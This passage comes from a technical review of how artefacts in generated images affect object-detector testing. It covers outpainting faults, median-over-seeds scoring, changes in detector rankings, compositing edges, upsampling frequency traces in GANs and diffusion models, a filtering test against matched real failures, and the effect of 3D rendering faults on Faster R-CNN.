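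Other outpainting faults leave the box intact but can lower the detector's confidence. The model may repaint the car's own pixels, so it looks less like a car. It may also put the car in an impossible place. SCROD's outpainting model had no information about the road, and some of its cars were on trees or on the sea. Detectors use an object's surroundings as well as its shape, so a detector could reasonably mistake a car on water for a boat.

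### Four outpainting methods compared

Boreiko and colleagues compared four outpainting methods before testing detectors with BEV2EGO. They placed two cars at random in each of 120 scenes and generated nine images per scene with each method, or 1,080 images per method.

| Method | Description | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inpainting | Ordinary Stable Diffusion inpainting model | Preserved the cars' pixels but often enlarged the cars or put them in unrealistic places |
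| LoRA | The same model, lightly retrained on street photographs | Changed the cars' pixels the most and did not follow the road |
| ControlNet | Stable Diffusion guided by the cars and a road map | Followed the road but changed the cars' colours and added artefacts |
| ControlNet + Inpainting | A blend of the two models' weights | Best on outlines and on questions about the image, and about as good as Inpainting at preserving pixels |

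One of the three kinds of measurement behind these results checked the car's outline. The team gave SAM the centre point of the original car, had it outline the object at that point in the finished picture, and calculated the IoU between the old and new outlines. This detects enlargement, but a single point is ambiguous because it could refer to a door or the whole car. Eshratifar and colleagues gave SAM several points inside and outside the object, and segmented the original picture in the same way for a fair comparison.

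To check the scene as a whole, a visual question-answering model answered nine fixed questions, and the score was the share of answers that matched the expected ones. Four questions are about the cars' colours, two about whether the cars are present, two about the road, and one about whether the cars are driving. None covers damaged textures. The expected answer to one question is "asphalted road", and "snow" and "sand" count as wrong, so an image that faithfully follows one of BEV2EGO's prompts for a snowy street or a beach could lose a point.

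The remaining measurements compare pixels inside the original outline. One is MS-SSIM, and the other is the size of the pixel difference,

$$\lVert m \odot (x - x_0)\rVert_2$$

where $x_0$ is the picture before outpainting, $x$ is the finished picture, and $m$ is 1 on the car and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying by $m$ discards everything outside the car, so a car that has grown a trailer can still get a perfect score. This explains how the ordinary inpainting model could do well on pixels while enlarging the cars.

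The comparison shows which method produced the fewest faults, but not how many of the remaining faults made a detector fail. Boreiko and colleagues do not describe discarding individual faulty images before testing the detector. Instead, they relied on generating each scene several times.

### The median over nine random seeds

For the detector test, the team generated 1,200 two-car scenes with nine random seeds each. They scored the results with the Mean Median Score (MMS), which is lower for better detectors:

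$$\mathrm{MMS} = \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i=1}^{n_t}\Bigl(1 - \operatorname*{median}_{j=1,\dots,9}\;\max_k\, p_{jk}(\gamma_i)\Bigr)$$

Here $p_{jk}(\gamma_i)$ is the detector's confidence that box $k$ in image $j$ contains a car. Only boxes whose IoU with the reference is at least $\gamma_i$ count, and an image with no such box gets 0. The sum runs over $n_t$ thresholds, either 0.5 alone or ten values from 0.5 to 0.95.

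Suppose that at a threshold of 0.5 the nine images give confidences of 0.93, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.88, 0.86, 0.85, 0 and 0, and that the generator ruined the car in the last two. The median is 0.88, so the scene scores 12%. The mean is 0.69, which would give a score of 31%. But if the generator ruins the car in five of the nine images, the median is 0 and the scene scores 100%, the worst possible result.

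A median therefore removes the effect of occasional glitches but not of a fault that affects most of the images. The table is based on the assumption that a fault always makes the detector miss the car and is equally likely in every image.

| Share of images with the fault | Share of scenes with the fault in at least five of nine images |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09% |
| 30% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 90% |
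| 100% | 100% |

The median nearly eliminates the 10% fault but makes the 70% fault look more common than it is. Real faults are also unevenly spread. If a generator garbles cars every time they appear at one unusual angle, but at no other angle, the fault will be rare overall, yet the median will not remove it from scenes with that angle. Boreiko and colleagues used several seeds to find errors that persist when uncontrolled details change, which they regarded as true systematic errors. An error that persists must come from something the nine images share, but that could be a consistent generator fault.

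In its examples with outpainted streets, SCROD kept the car's seed fixed and changed only the background's, so the images shared the same car. The detector FCOS labelled a purple SUV on a foggy beach as a bus in all 16 images, but any flaw in the generated SUV would also have been present in all 16.

Boreiko and colleagues argue that an error made mainly by one detector does not come from the generator. Another detector, Faster R-CNN, made no mistakes on the 16 beach images. This is good evidence that the SUV had not turned into a bus, but FCOS could still be more sensitive to some artefact than Faster R-CNN is. When given larger versions of the pictures, FCOS recognised the car in 13 of the 16. This points more towards a weakness in FCOS with small cars, because shrinking a picture tends to blur fine artefacts away. In a second example, turning a purple coupé by 10 degrees corrected all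 16 errors. This is less informative because Zero-1-to-3 had to redraw the car at the new angle, which could have removed a flaw.

The same argument casts doubt on one BEV2EGO result. All ten models tested did worse on white sedans than on sedans in general, with Faster R-CNN's MMS rising from 11.3% to 28.2%. White sedans are common on real roads, so a fault in the generated ones is a plausible cause. White cars could also be hard to see against snow.

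### Why the ranking of detectors changed

YOLOv5x6, a large version of the YOLO detector, did best on real COCO photographs but poorly in BEV2EGO. The usual score on COCO is mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer wrong boxes.

| Detector | mAP on COCO (higher is better) | MMS at IoU 0.5 (lower is better) | MMS over ten thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
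| YOLOv5x6 | 54.1 | 31.5 | 46.3 |
| RT-DETR-l | 52.4 | 17.6 | 35.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 46.7 | 11.2 | 34.0 |
| YOLOv8n | 36.6 | 43.2 | 56.4 |
| YOLOv5n | 27.5 | 49.5 | 64.5 |

Boreiko and colleagues take the change as a reason to test detectors on their weakest cases as well as on average. On that reading, YOLOv5x6 has a genuine weakness, perhaps with partly hidden cars, that does not show up in its COCO score. Alternatively, it may detect real cars well but be more sensitive to artefacts than Faster R-CNN is.

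Badly wrong outlines are unlikely to explain the change, since they would lower the box overlap for every detector. They also cannot have been very common, because OneFormer, a model trained on driving scenes, had an MMS of only 8.6% on the same images at an IoU of 0.5. If a car had vanished or more than doubled in size in most of its nine images, OneFormer should have scored close to 100% on it, so this can have happened to at most about 9% of the cars. Smaller enlargements could have been much more common, because a perfect detector would score 0% at an IoU of 0.5 on the car that grew by 20% in each direction, but 60% over the ten thresholds.

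Subtler artefacts could affect one detector more than another. In the earlier SCROD tests, which used single generated cars on plain coloured backgrounds, YOLOv5x6 had the lowest average error rate of five detectors, at 7%, compared with 27% for Faster R-CNN. The order reversed in the BEV2EGO tests, which included generated streets. This fits the artefact explanation, but BEV2EGO also added a second car and used a different score.

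The score itself may account for much of the change. MMS depends on how confident a detector is, whereas mAP uses confidence only to rank the boxes. A detector that finds every car with a confidence of 0.7 has an MMS of 30%, and one that finds them with a confidence of 0.9 has an MMS of 10%, even if the second also draws hundreds of boxes where there is no car. At an IoU of 0.5, all five YOLO versions scored worse than all five other models, as they would if YOLO detectors gave lower confidences. Setting a suitable confidence cut-off for each detector and counting missed cars would test this. Repeating the ranking without the visibly faulty images would then help distinguish a genuine weakness from sensitivity to artefacts.

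### The comparison with real photographs

To see whether the findings carry over to real images, Boreiko and colleagues took photographs of two cars, cut the cars out with SAM and moved one in front of the other. This gave 600 pictures with six backgrounds and varying degrees of overlap. They compared the detectors' scores on these pictures with their scores on generated cars seen from the side. The rank correlation, averaged over the degrees of overlap, was 0.91. For $n$ detectors it is

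$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a detector's two ranks. With five detectors, swapping two neighbours gives 0.90, so the two orders were nearly the same.

The photographs contained no outpainted streets or redrawn cars, so the ranking probably does not depend on artefacts of those kinds. But the car in front had a cut edge in both sets, and a detector that is sensitive to such edges, or that gives low confidences to everything, would rank low in both. The agreement was also weaker, at 0.66, when the team included all ten models.

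The correlation concerns how the detectors rank, not individual failures. It doesn't show that YOLOv5x6 would mistake a real sports car on a snowy street for a boat, as it did with a generated one. Boreiko and colleagues knew of no real dataset that matched their scenes closely enough to check this.

The edge where one inserted object covers another is a known weak point. *PICS* (2026), which describes a method for inserting objects in pairs, reports faults at this edge in two older insertion models. One of them, AnyDoor, often merged the new object with the earlier one or shrank it.

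### Objects pasted from other photographs

Researchers had seen pasted objects disturb detectors before diffusion models became common. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it around. The detector missed the elephant in some positions and labelled it a chair in one. It also missed a cup and some books elsewhere in the room.

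They then moved pasted objects across 29 pictures and compared the boxes around the original objects before and after. A position counted as affected if the average overlap between the old and new boxes fell below 0.5.

| Positions included | Share affected |
|---|---|
| All | 20.6% |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any original object | 6.7% |
| Pasted object covers no original object | 4.5% |

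Most of the effect therefore came from occlusion, which also happens in real scenes. For the rest, Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest several causes, including the abrupt edges that pasting creates and unfamiliar combinations of objects, such as elephants and books. Similar errors occurred when they copied an object to another place in the same picture, so unfamiliar combinations cannot be the only cause. However, the copies still had cut edges, and the experiment had no control with an edge but no added object.

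MetaOD, a testing program, was designed to avoid the problem by ignoring the pasted object. Wang (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, reasoned that unnatural blending could affect detection of that object, but that the boxes around everything else should stay the same. The program inserted objects without covering existing ones and reported a failure if any other box changed too much. It found 38,345 failures in 292,206 images across eight detectors, or 13%. It compared each result with the detector's own output on the original picture, so a failure could also mean that a false box had disappeared.

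Ignoring the pasted object does not stop its edges from affecting the detection of nearby objects. In a pilot test, placing objects close to existing ones produced 2,529 failures, compared with 1,454 for random positions. Either crowding or edge artefacts could explain the difference. Wang measured naturalness by comparing the directions of edges in the pictures before and after insertion, and found them about 99% alike. But this score also covers the whole image, so an obvious border around the pasted object would barely have lowered it.

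Some evidence suggests that the failures were useful. Adding failing images to a detector's training data raised its mAP on 100 real driving photographs from 9.3 to 10.5, while adding unselected MetaOD images lowered it to 8.6. This improvement is hard to attribute to artefacts, though 100 photographs is a small test.

### Inpainted objects and blank patches

Mütze and colleagues ran the kind of control that the elephant experiment lacked. They wanted to know whether Grounding DINO was detecting the inpainted objects in their street photographs or merely the traces of inpainting. They gave it the prompt "object on the street" and pictures with different contents in place of the original object:

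| Contents | Detected |
|---|---|
| Plain white oval | 175 of 179 |
| Plain grey oval | 162 of 179 |
| Patch of road copied from the same picture | 1 of 16 |
| Failed inpainting with no object | 0 of 21 |

The ovals show that a shape with a sharp outline is enough to trigger a detection, but a white oval on a road is arguably an object. The copied patches also had visible borders, but the detector reported almost none of them. Inpainting traces alone therefore rarely lead to a detection, although the last two samples are small. These controls test whether artefacts make a detector report something, not whether they can hide an object that is there.

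The team inpainted different objects at the same place in each scene, and the same scenes kept producing misses. The number of misses per scene correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 between four sets of inpaintings made with slightly different settings, and at 0.44 to 0.61 between those sets and the real photographs. A lower correlation with the photographs is expected, because each scene had only one real object but 20 inpainted ones per set. Some places therefore seem to be genuinely difficult for the detector. However, the weaker correlation means that artefacts that depend on the location could also cause some misses, for instance if the inpainting model blends objects badly into dark road.

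### Later checks on compositing

Few studies have measured compositing artefacts. *Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes* (2026) lists mismatched light, colour and perspective as risks of placing cut-out objects on generated backgrounds. The researchers saw no gross artefacts by eye, but they had no labelled set of composites for a formal assessment.

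A tester could check for an edge effect by varying how the car is blended into the background of a failing image. If the failure disappears with a softer edge, the edge is the likely cause. The method borrows from *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017), which describes training detectors on several composites of each scene that differ only in blending. The detectors learned to ignore the blending, and average precision rose by 8 points compared with no blending.

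Another check is to replace a real object with a generated copy. If the detector finds the object in the original photograph but misses the copy, the miss is probably spurious. *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (2025) replaced 372 objects in driving scenes this way, using a view of the same object from another moment as the reference. A detector that had not been trained on such images still detected the copies well, though slightly less well than the real objects.

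*ReactBench-AD* avoids outpainting by rendering 3D models of pedestrians and cars into real driving images. It matches their blur, noise and colour to the camera and changes only the pixels of the object and its shadow. A manual check of 100 views found no object that wrongly covered something closer or was wrongly hidden. An ordinary detector missed only 0.7% of the inserted objects, even though detections already present in the original image didn't count. Compositing faults can therefore have caused at most that share of misses, and most of the missed objects were poorly lit or partly out of view. However, all the objects were close to the car carrying the camera, and faults in small, distant ones could matter more.

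## Frequency traces left by image upsampling

Frequency artefacts come from upsampling, the step that enlarges a small array into a full image. They run through the whole image and are often invisible, unlike the faults around a pasted or outpainted car, which lie at its edge, where a tester can look for them. There is good evidence that generators leave frequency artefacts, but much less that these make detectors fail.

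### The spectrum of an image

A program can rebuild any row of pixels by adding up waves of different frequencies, and the spectrum is the strength of each wave. Low-frequency waves account for gradual changes, such as a wall that darkens from left to right, while high-frequency waves account for edges and fine texture. The highest-frequency wave switches between light and dark at every pixel, so it repeats every two pixels.

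For a row of $N$ pixels $x[0],\dots,x[N-1]$, the discrete Fourier transform gives the spectrum:

$$X[k]=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x[n]\,e^{-2\pi i kn/N}$$

Here $k$ is the number of times the wave repeats across the row, and the size of $X[k]$ is the wave's strength. $X[0]$ is the sum of the row's pixel values, so it is proportional to the row's average brightness. For a whole picture, the program applies the same formula along the rows and then the columns.

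Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so low frequencies hold most of the power in its spectrum. *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2020) cites studies which found that power falls to about a quarter each time the frequency doubles. A pattern with a fixed spacing appears as an isolated peak on this smooth curve. Averaging the spectra of thousands of images makes the peak clearer, because the differences between scenes average out and the shared pattern remains.

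### How upsampling creates a grid

Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019), in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images*, showed that the two most common upsampling methods in GANs amount to the same procedure. The program inserts a zero after each number, then runs a filter over the result to fill the gaps. Let $y$ be the row after the zeros go in, so that $y[2n]=x[n]$ and every other entry is 0. Half the terms of its spectrum vanish:

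$$Y[k]=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x[n]\,e^{-2\pi i k(2n)/(2N)}=X[k \bmod N]$$

The twos cancel, which leaves the original formula. That formula gives the same answer for $k$ and $k+N$, because the extra factor $e^{-2\pi i n}$ equals 1. The longer row therefore contains the original spectrum twice, with the second copy spread over the high frequencies. The value $X[0]$, usually by far the largest, reappears at $k=N$, which in a row of $2N$ pixels is the wave that alternates at every pixel. A photograph has almost no power at that frequency.

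The filter is supposed to remove the second copy. In a transposed convolution, the generator learns the filter's weights during training, and nothing guarantees that they will do so. Suppose the input is a flat grey area, 1, 1, 1, 1, the stride is 2 (the output is twice as long as the input), and the filter has three weights, all equal to 1:

1. Inserting zeros gives 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.
2. The filter replaces each number with the sum of itself and its two neighbours. A 0 between two 1s becomes 2, and a 1 between two 0s stays 1.
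3. Away from the ends, the output is 2, 1, 2, 1.

The flat area now has stripes, which form a wave that goes 0.5 above and below an average of 1.5. With weights $a$, $b$ and $c$, the output alternates between $a+c$ and $b$, so the stripes disappear only if $a+c=b$, as with the weights 1, 2, 1. In a picture, stripes in both directions combine into a checkerboard pattern.

Each further doubling stretches the pattern, so stripes that repeat every two pixels after the first doubling repeat every four after the second and every eight after the third. Zhang and colleagues found bright spots a quarter and three-quarters of the way across the spectrum of a generated face, and traced them to two successive doublings. The pattern can also be visible in the image itself. *Spectral Distribution Aware Image Generation* (2020) includes a face generated by an early GAN, with a grid across the plain background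 that is just visible in the original and obvious after sharpening.

The other common method, nearest-neighbour interpolation, repeats each pixel in the gap beside it. This keeps flat areas flat, but elsewhere it weakens the second copy of the spectrum without removing it. A stronger filter would remove more of that copy but blur the image more.

### Experiments that changed only the upsampling

Frank and colleagues tested whether upsampling causes the peaks by training StyleGAN on photographs of bedrooms three times, changing only the upsampling method. The standard version copies each pixel and then smooths with the weights 1, 2, 1. One variant left out the smoothing, and the other used the wider filter 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. As the filter got wider, the average spectrum over 10,000 images became smoother and the artefacts became fainter.

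For each version, the team also trained simple linear classifiers to separate generated images from real ones. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Upsampling in StyleGAN | Accuracy from the spectrum | Accuracy from the pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 98.2% | 74.8% |
| Copying, then 1, 2, 1 | 86.0% | 62.1% |
| Copying, then 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 84.2% | 52.6% |

Better upsampling weakened the trace but did not remove it. With the widest filter, the pixels contained almost nothing a linear classifier could use, but the spectrum still contained plenty, and the frequencies the classifier relied on still formed a grid. A small neural network separated all three versions from real photographs with 100% accuracy.

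Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021), in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, changed only the last upsampling step, reasoning that earlier layers produce arrays too coarse to contain the highest frequencies. They trained 39 generators on small pictures of faces, combining three GANs that differed only in their training objective with 13 versions of the last step. In images from all 15 generators that inserted zeros, power at the highest frequencies did not fall off as it does in photographs. Of the 24 that interpolated, 22 avoided the problem, and their images scored about as well for quality as those from the original generators.

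The team then tried an existing real-or-fake classifier that uses three numbers describing how the spectrum falls off. It recognised between 68% and 100% of the images from the modified generators that inserted zeros, but less than 0.5% of those from generators that interpolated.

This seems to conflict with the 84% that Frank and colleagues still achieved with the widest filter. The results probably differ because they trained a new classifier for each version of StyleGAN, so each classifier could use whatever trace remained. Chandrasegaran and colleagues trained theirs on images from the original, zero-inserting generators and then tested it on images from the others. Their near-zero result shows that the old trace had gone, but the images could still contain a different one. The three numbers also come from an average over all directions in the spectrum, which can hide isolated peaks.

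Frequency traces depend on the training penalty as well as the upsampling method. In *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021) trained generators to reproduce ten given images. With an ordinary penalty on pixel errors, generators that upsampled by inserting zeros produced checkerboards, because a faint high-frequency error adds little to that penalty. When the team also penalised errors in the logarithm of the spectrum, the filters after the upsampling step learned to cancel the pattern. Interpolation instead biased the generators towards too little fine detail, and the extra penalty helped less with this. A detector could miss a distant pedestrian because the generator never produced the fine detail, and filtering the image afterwards would not restore it.

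### Traces in diffusion models

In diffusion models that work on a compressed image, the decoder does the upsampling. *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2023) compared three such models. Two had decoders that enlarge the latent fourfold, and the spectra of their images had peaks at multiples of 1/4 of a cycle per pixel. The third model's decoder enlarges the latent eightfold, and the peaks were at multiples of 1/8. Repeated doubling would produce these spacings.

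*Beyond Spectral Peaks* (Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues, 2025) shows that newer generators still leave peaks, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux 1.1 Pro and DALL-E 3. It also presents a classifier that needs no training and measures the power on a grid of frequencies with a period of eight pixels. With a threshold set to flag 5% of real photographs, the classifier recognised every Flux 1.1 Pro image and 98.5% of those from DALL-E 3, but only 59% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5. The strength of the pattern therefore appears to vary a lot between generators.

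Hu, Hong and colleagues (2026) report in *S2F-Net* that diffusion images lack the clusters of high-frequency power typical of GANs. They compared average spectra of whole images, which mostly reflect the scene. Corvi's and Mandelli's teams first subtracted a denoised copy of each image, which removes most of the scene and leaves faint patterns. The findings can both be right if diffusion models leave weaker peaks than the older GANs did.

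Some traces are specific to one decoder. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) uses the fact that an image produced by a decoder changes very little when passed through the same autoencoder (the decoder and its matching encoder). At a 5% false-alarm rate, the method identified 94–100% of images from four Stable Diffusion versions when it used each version's exact autoencoder, but only 7–42% when it used a nearly identical one. Resizing an image once and resaving it as a JPEG, or blurring it mildly, lowered the method's performance by 19 to 27 points.

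Some traces are in the low frequencies. In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) added noise step by step to 1,000 real photographs and had Stable Diffusion remove it. If they stopped adding noise early enough, the result looked almost the same as the original. They then combined the low frequencies of one version with the high frequencies of the other. The verdicts of real-or-fake classifiers based on large pretrained vision models depended mostly on the low frequencies. Replacing only the lowest frequencies of a regenerated picture with those of the photograph was enough to change the verdict from fake to real.

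That experiment used two old versions of Stable Diffusion. But the same kind of classifier, trained only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, also recognised images from PixelDiT, a late-2025 model with no separate decoder. Blurring an image therefore does not reliably remove everything a generator left in it.

### Whether the traces make a detector fail

All of these experiments used models trained to recognise generated images, which will use any consistent difference between real and generated images, however small. A car detector is not trained to respond to such differences, though a strong enough pattern might still disturb it.

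There is little direct evidence of how these traces affect detectors. The closest published test appears to be *Compressing Sensor Data for Remote Assistance of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), which describes running SSD, a car detector, on camera images and on copies produced by a GAN and a variational autoencoder. Detection was better on the GAN's copies than on the autoencoder's, and it improved when the GAN could store more data per image. On some copies, SSD found more cars than in the original. But both models compressed the images heavily, which also removed real detail, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of a periodic pattern.

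*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier trained on real photographs that had been passed through the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Flux, then tested on untouched photographs.

| Training photographs | Accuracy on whole images | Accuracy on high frequencies only |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 73.0% | 51.6% |
| Through Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder | 70.5% | 37.6% |
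| Through SDXL's autoencoder | 69.7% | 37.1% |
| Through Flux's autoencoder | 70.6% | 37.7% |

The autoencoders badly damaged the fine detail, but a classifier that could use the whole picture lost only about three points. In the same study, Faster R-CNN had an average precision of 20.2 on real images after training on real photographs, 11.9 after training on fully generated images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 3.1 after training on those from Qwen-Image, a 2025 model. The lower score for the newer model may partly reflect the fact that newer generators produce less varied pictures, which would hurt training even if every pixel were perfect.

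In both experiments the faults were in the training images. Testers do the reverse when they show generated images to a detector trained on real ones. Adamkiewicz and colleagues also tested classifiers trained on real photographs, which did comparatively well on generated images. This suggests that ordinary traces rarely cause errors on their own, but generated objects are often large, centred and easy to recognise, which could hide some of the harm.

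*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) introduced a method for measuring how recognition models respond to each frequency. It adds a single wave to the test images, records the error rate, and repeats this for every frequency to map which waves cause the most errors. In *AugMix* (2019), an ordinary classifier of small photographs performed well with low-frequency waves but misclassified more than 80% of images when the wave was high-frequency. Training on mixtures of altered copies of each image made the classifier much less sensitive.

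The sensitivity also depends on the data. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that a classifier trained on the same small photographs was sensitive to fast waves, while one trained on pictures of house numbers was not. According to *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023), the model's design and training method also affect the sensitivity.

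These results make it plausible that a generator's grid could disturb some detectors, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens. The test images were mostly 32 by 32 pixels, and the researchers didn't base the strength of the added waves on any generator. A detector may also shrink its input before processing it. Halving an image's width and height with proper smoothing removes a pattern that repeats every two pixels, but one that repeats every eight pixels remains and then repeats every four.

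A tester could make the same kind of map for the detector by adding waves to real road photographs, at the strength of the peaks measured in the generator's output. A grid with a period of eight pixels contains only 33 distinct frequencies, so the experiment would take little compute.

### A filtering test with matched photographs

If a detector has already failed on a generated image, the tester can remove the suspected pattern and see whether the failure goes away. Filtering changes real images too, so the result means little without a comparison:

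1. Collect the failing generated images in uncompressed form, along with real photographs that show the same kind of object at a similar size and in similar light. The photographs should also be ones on which the detector failed, with similar confidence scores.
2. Apply the same filter to both sets.
3. Run the detector again and count how many objects it now finds in each set.
4. Subtract the share of real failures that recovered from the share of generated failures that recovered.

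The photographs must also be failures because the generated images were chosen for failing. Almost any small change could push a car that scored just below the detector's threshold over it, so a set made up entirely of failures will appear to improve after any filtering. Suppose 40 of 100 generated failures recover, and 10 of 100 real ones. The excess is 30 percentage points, give or take about 11 for chance. Without the photographs, the tester would have attributed all 40 failures to the pattern.

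The most precise filter is the one that Mandelli and colleagues used. For a pattern that repeats every $P$ pixels, it multiplies the spectrum by

$$M(f_x,f_y)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } f_x \text{ and } f_y \text{ are both multiples of } 1/P,\text{ except } (0,0)\\ 1 & \text{elsewhere}\end{cases}$$

The exception preserves the average brightness. With $P=8$ and a 512 by 512 pixel image, this deletes 63 of 262,144 values. The team had to widen the holes slightly to remove the peaks fully.

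| Generated failures | Real failures | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Many recover | Few recover | The removed pattern contributed to the failures, so they are probably spurious |
| Many recover | Similar share recovers | The failures were borderline, or the detector is sensitive to fine patterns in general |
| Few recover | Few recover | The removed pattern was not needed for the failures, which may be genuine or have another cause |
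| Few recover | Many recover | The sets are badly matched, or the filter damages the generated images more |

The third outcome does not rule out the generator as the cause, because the filter does not remove misshapen outlines, garbled surfaces or the low-frequency traces that Cozzolino and colleagues found. The tester should also filter some images of each kind on which the detector succeeded. If the detector starts to miss objects in those, the filter is too strong for the tester to learn much about the failures.

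Blurring the image, or shrinking it and enlarging it again, removes a wider range of traces than the narrow filter, but it can also remove other fine detail such as drizzle and sensor noise. If a detector misses a cyclist in generated drizzle and finds the cyclist after blurring, the blur may have removed the drizzle along with the artefact, which makes it hard to tell which one caused the miss. The narrow filter is safer here, although it would also weaken a real railing or brick wall whose spacing matched that of the trace.

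Filters can leave traces of their own. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) warns that resizing, JPEG compression and added noise all introduce high-frequency artefacts. Mandelli and colleagues applied the narrow filter to real photographs that had passed through an autoencoder. Even this filter more than doubled the number that one real-or-fake classifier flagged as generated, although it had removed the pattern that was expected to make them detectable.

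The autoencoder also allows the opposite test, in which the tester takes real photographs where the detector finds the object and passes them through the generator's autoencoder. The scene, the object and the reference box stay the same, so a new miss must come from the autoencoder. If the narrow filter then restores the detection, the periodic pattern is the likely cause. If not, lost detail is more likely. Pandey's results suggest that the tester must use the exact version of the autoencoder that the generator uses. If the detector still finds nearly everything, the autoencoder's traces are probably not enough to explain the original failures, though the diffusion process could have added other traces.

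### The robustness argument

Real images also contain periodic patterns. JPEG compression processes an image in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and leaves a grid with that spacing. Resizing and rotation leave patterns from interpolation. Most colour cameras record only one colour at each pixel, in a repeating mosaic, and fill in the other two by interpolation, which is a form of upsampling. A detector that misses a cyclist because of a generator's eight-pixel grid might also miss one in a compressed camera image, so some engineers might see no need to separate these failures from genuine ones.

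Corvi and colleagues found the JPEG grid in the output of diffusion models trained entirely on JPEG-compressed photographs of bedrooms. The models had learned to reproduce the compression artefacts. A detector failure caused by that grid would involve a pattern that real cameras and software also produce.

This is a good reason to keep such failures. But if the filtering test points to the grid in the earlier example of cyclists on wet cobblestones, the tester has found that the detector is sensitive to an eight-pixel pattern of a certain strength. The failure rate on the generated images then cannot be used to estimate the rate on wet streets, and the pattern is still not a triggering condition.

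The new finding also needs its own evidence, because a generator's grid may be stronger than anything the vehicle's camera produces or have a different spacing, and some vehicles may not compress images before detection. The tester would have to take real photographs, process them as the vehicle does, vary the compression, and count the misses. If the misses increase, the remedy is to change the compression or retrain the detector on compressed images.

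## Faulty shadows and textures, tested one at a time

A filter can remove a periodic pattern and leave the scene almost unchanged, but it cannot correct a shadow that points the wrong way or a brick wall whose rows don't line up. To test whether such a fault makes a detector fail, a tester needs two versions of the same scene that differ only in the fault. This is difficult with image generators, because a new prompt or random seed usually changes much of the rest of the picture. The most carefully controlled experiment therefore used ordinary 3D graphics, where an artist can add one fault without changing the rest of the scene.

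### Five faults in household objects

Sudhakar, Hanzelka and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Sim2Real Gap using Digital Twins*, made matching sets of real and rendered pictures of household objects, including a mug, a power drill and a box of crackers. They put the objects on a table under a ceiling light and two floor lamps and photographed each one about 100 times with a phone. They also scanned the table and the room and measured the light at the centre of the table. They rendered 3D models of the objects in the scanned room, making 1,000 images of each from a similar range of distances and angles.

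The team then introduced five faults, one at a time. All five are common when a program builds a 3D model from photographs:

- Mesh noise makes the object's surface bumpy and deformed.
- Holes are missing pieces of the surface.
- Texture blur smears or doubles the pattern printed on the surface.
- Baked lighting gives the object light and shadows from a different, harshly lit place.
- Dim lighting reduces the light to 50% or 10% of its real strength.

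They trained the detector Faster R-CNN ten times on each version of the rendered images and tested it on the real photographs. Its average mAP after training on the clean renderings was 81.9.

| Fault in the training images | Mild | Medium | Severe | Largest fall from 81.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh noise | 81.2 | 69.2 | 65.7 | 16.3 |
| Texture blur | 82.3 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 12.1 |
| Baked lighting (one level) | – | – | 72.9 | 9.1 |
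| Holes | 78.9 | 80.1 | 80.0 | 3.1 |
| Dim lighting (two levels) | 81.5 | – | 81.1 | 0.8 |

With medium or severe mesh noise or blur, mAP varied between training runs with a standard deviation of four to five points. Averaged over ten runs, the large drops in mAP are well beyond that variation, but the difference between medium and severe blur is not.

The faults affected some objects much more than others. Baked lighting reduced the score for a box of pudding from 84 to 5, which accounts for more than half of the average fall. Severe mesh noise reduced the score for a pitcher from 90 to 5, and the detector most often mistook the pitcher for the coffee can, which has a similar shape and colour. Mesh noise caused many more confusions between objects, while texture blur mostly caused misses.

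Severe mesh noise was also the most harmful fault on two other sets of real photographs. Holes did more harm on those sets than in the matched room. On pictures of the objects in varied surroundings, severe holes lowered mAP from 67.2 to 55.2, so a fault that looks harmless in one setting may do harm in another.

### From training images to test images

As in the experiments by Adamkiewicz and colleagues, the faults were in the training images and the test images were real. The results show that surface shape, surface pattern and lighting all affect what a detector learns, but they do not measure how often a detector trained on fault-free images would fail on faulty ones.

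The effect could be larger in testing than in training, because a detector trained on thousands of bumpy objects can learn to ignore the bumps, whereas one trained on photographs has not had the chance to. It could also be smaller, because a fault in the training images can distort everything the detector learns about an object, while a fault in a test image doesn't change the detector. Someone could find out with the same renderings by training a detector on the clean set and testing it on each faulty one.

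*Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (Lindström, Hess and colleagues, 2024) did put the faults in the test images, though not one at a time. The study used a neural radiance field (NeRF), a model that learns a 3D scene from photographs and renders it from new viewpoints. The researchers held back some of the photographs from 111 daytime driving scenes without heavy rain, rendered the same views, and ran three detectors trained on real images on both the photographs and the renderings.

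All three detectors did worse on the renderings than on the photographs. FCOS3D, which estimates 3D boxes from a single camera image, lost more than half of its mAP. BEVFormer, which combines several cameras into an overhead view, lost the least. Most of the loss came from missed objects and false detections. The photographs and renderings showed the same vehicles in the same places, so scene difficulty cannot explain the extra errors.

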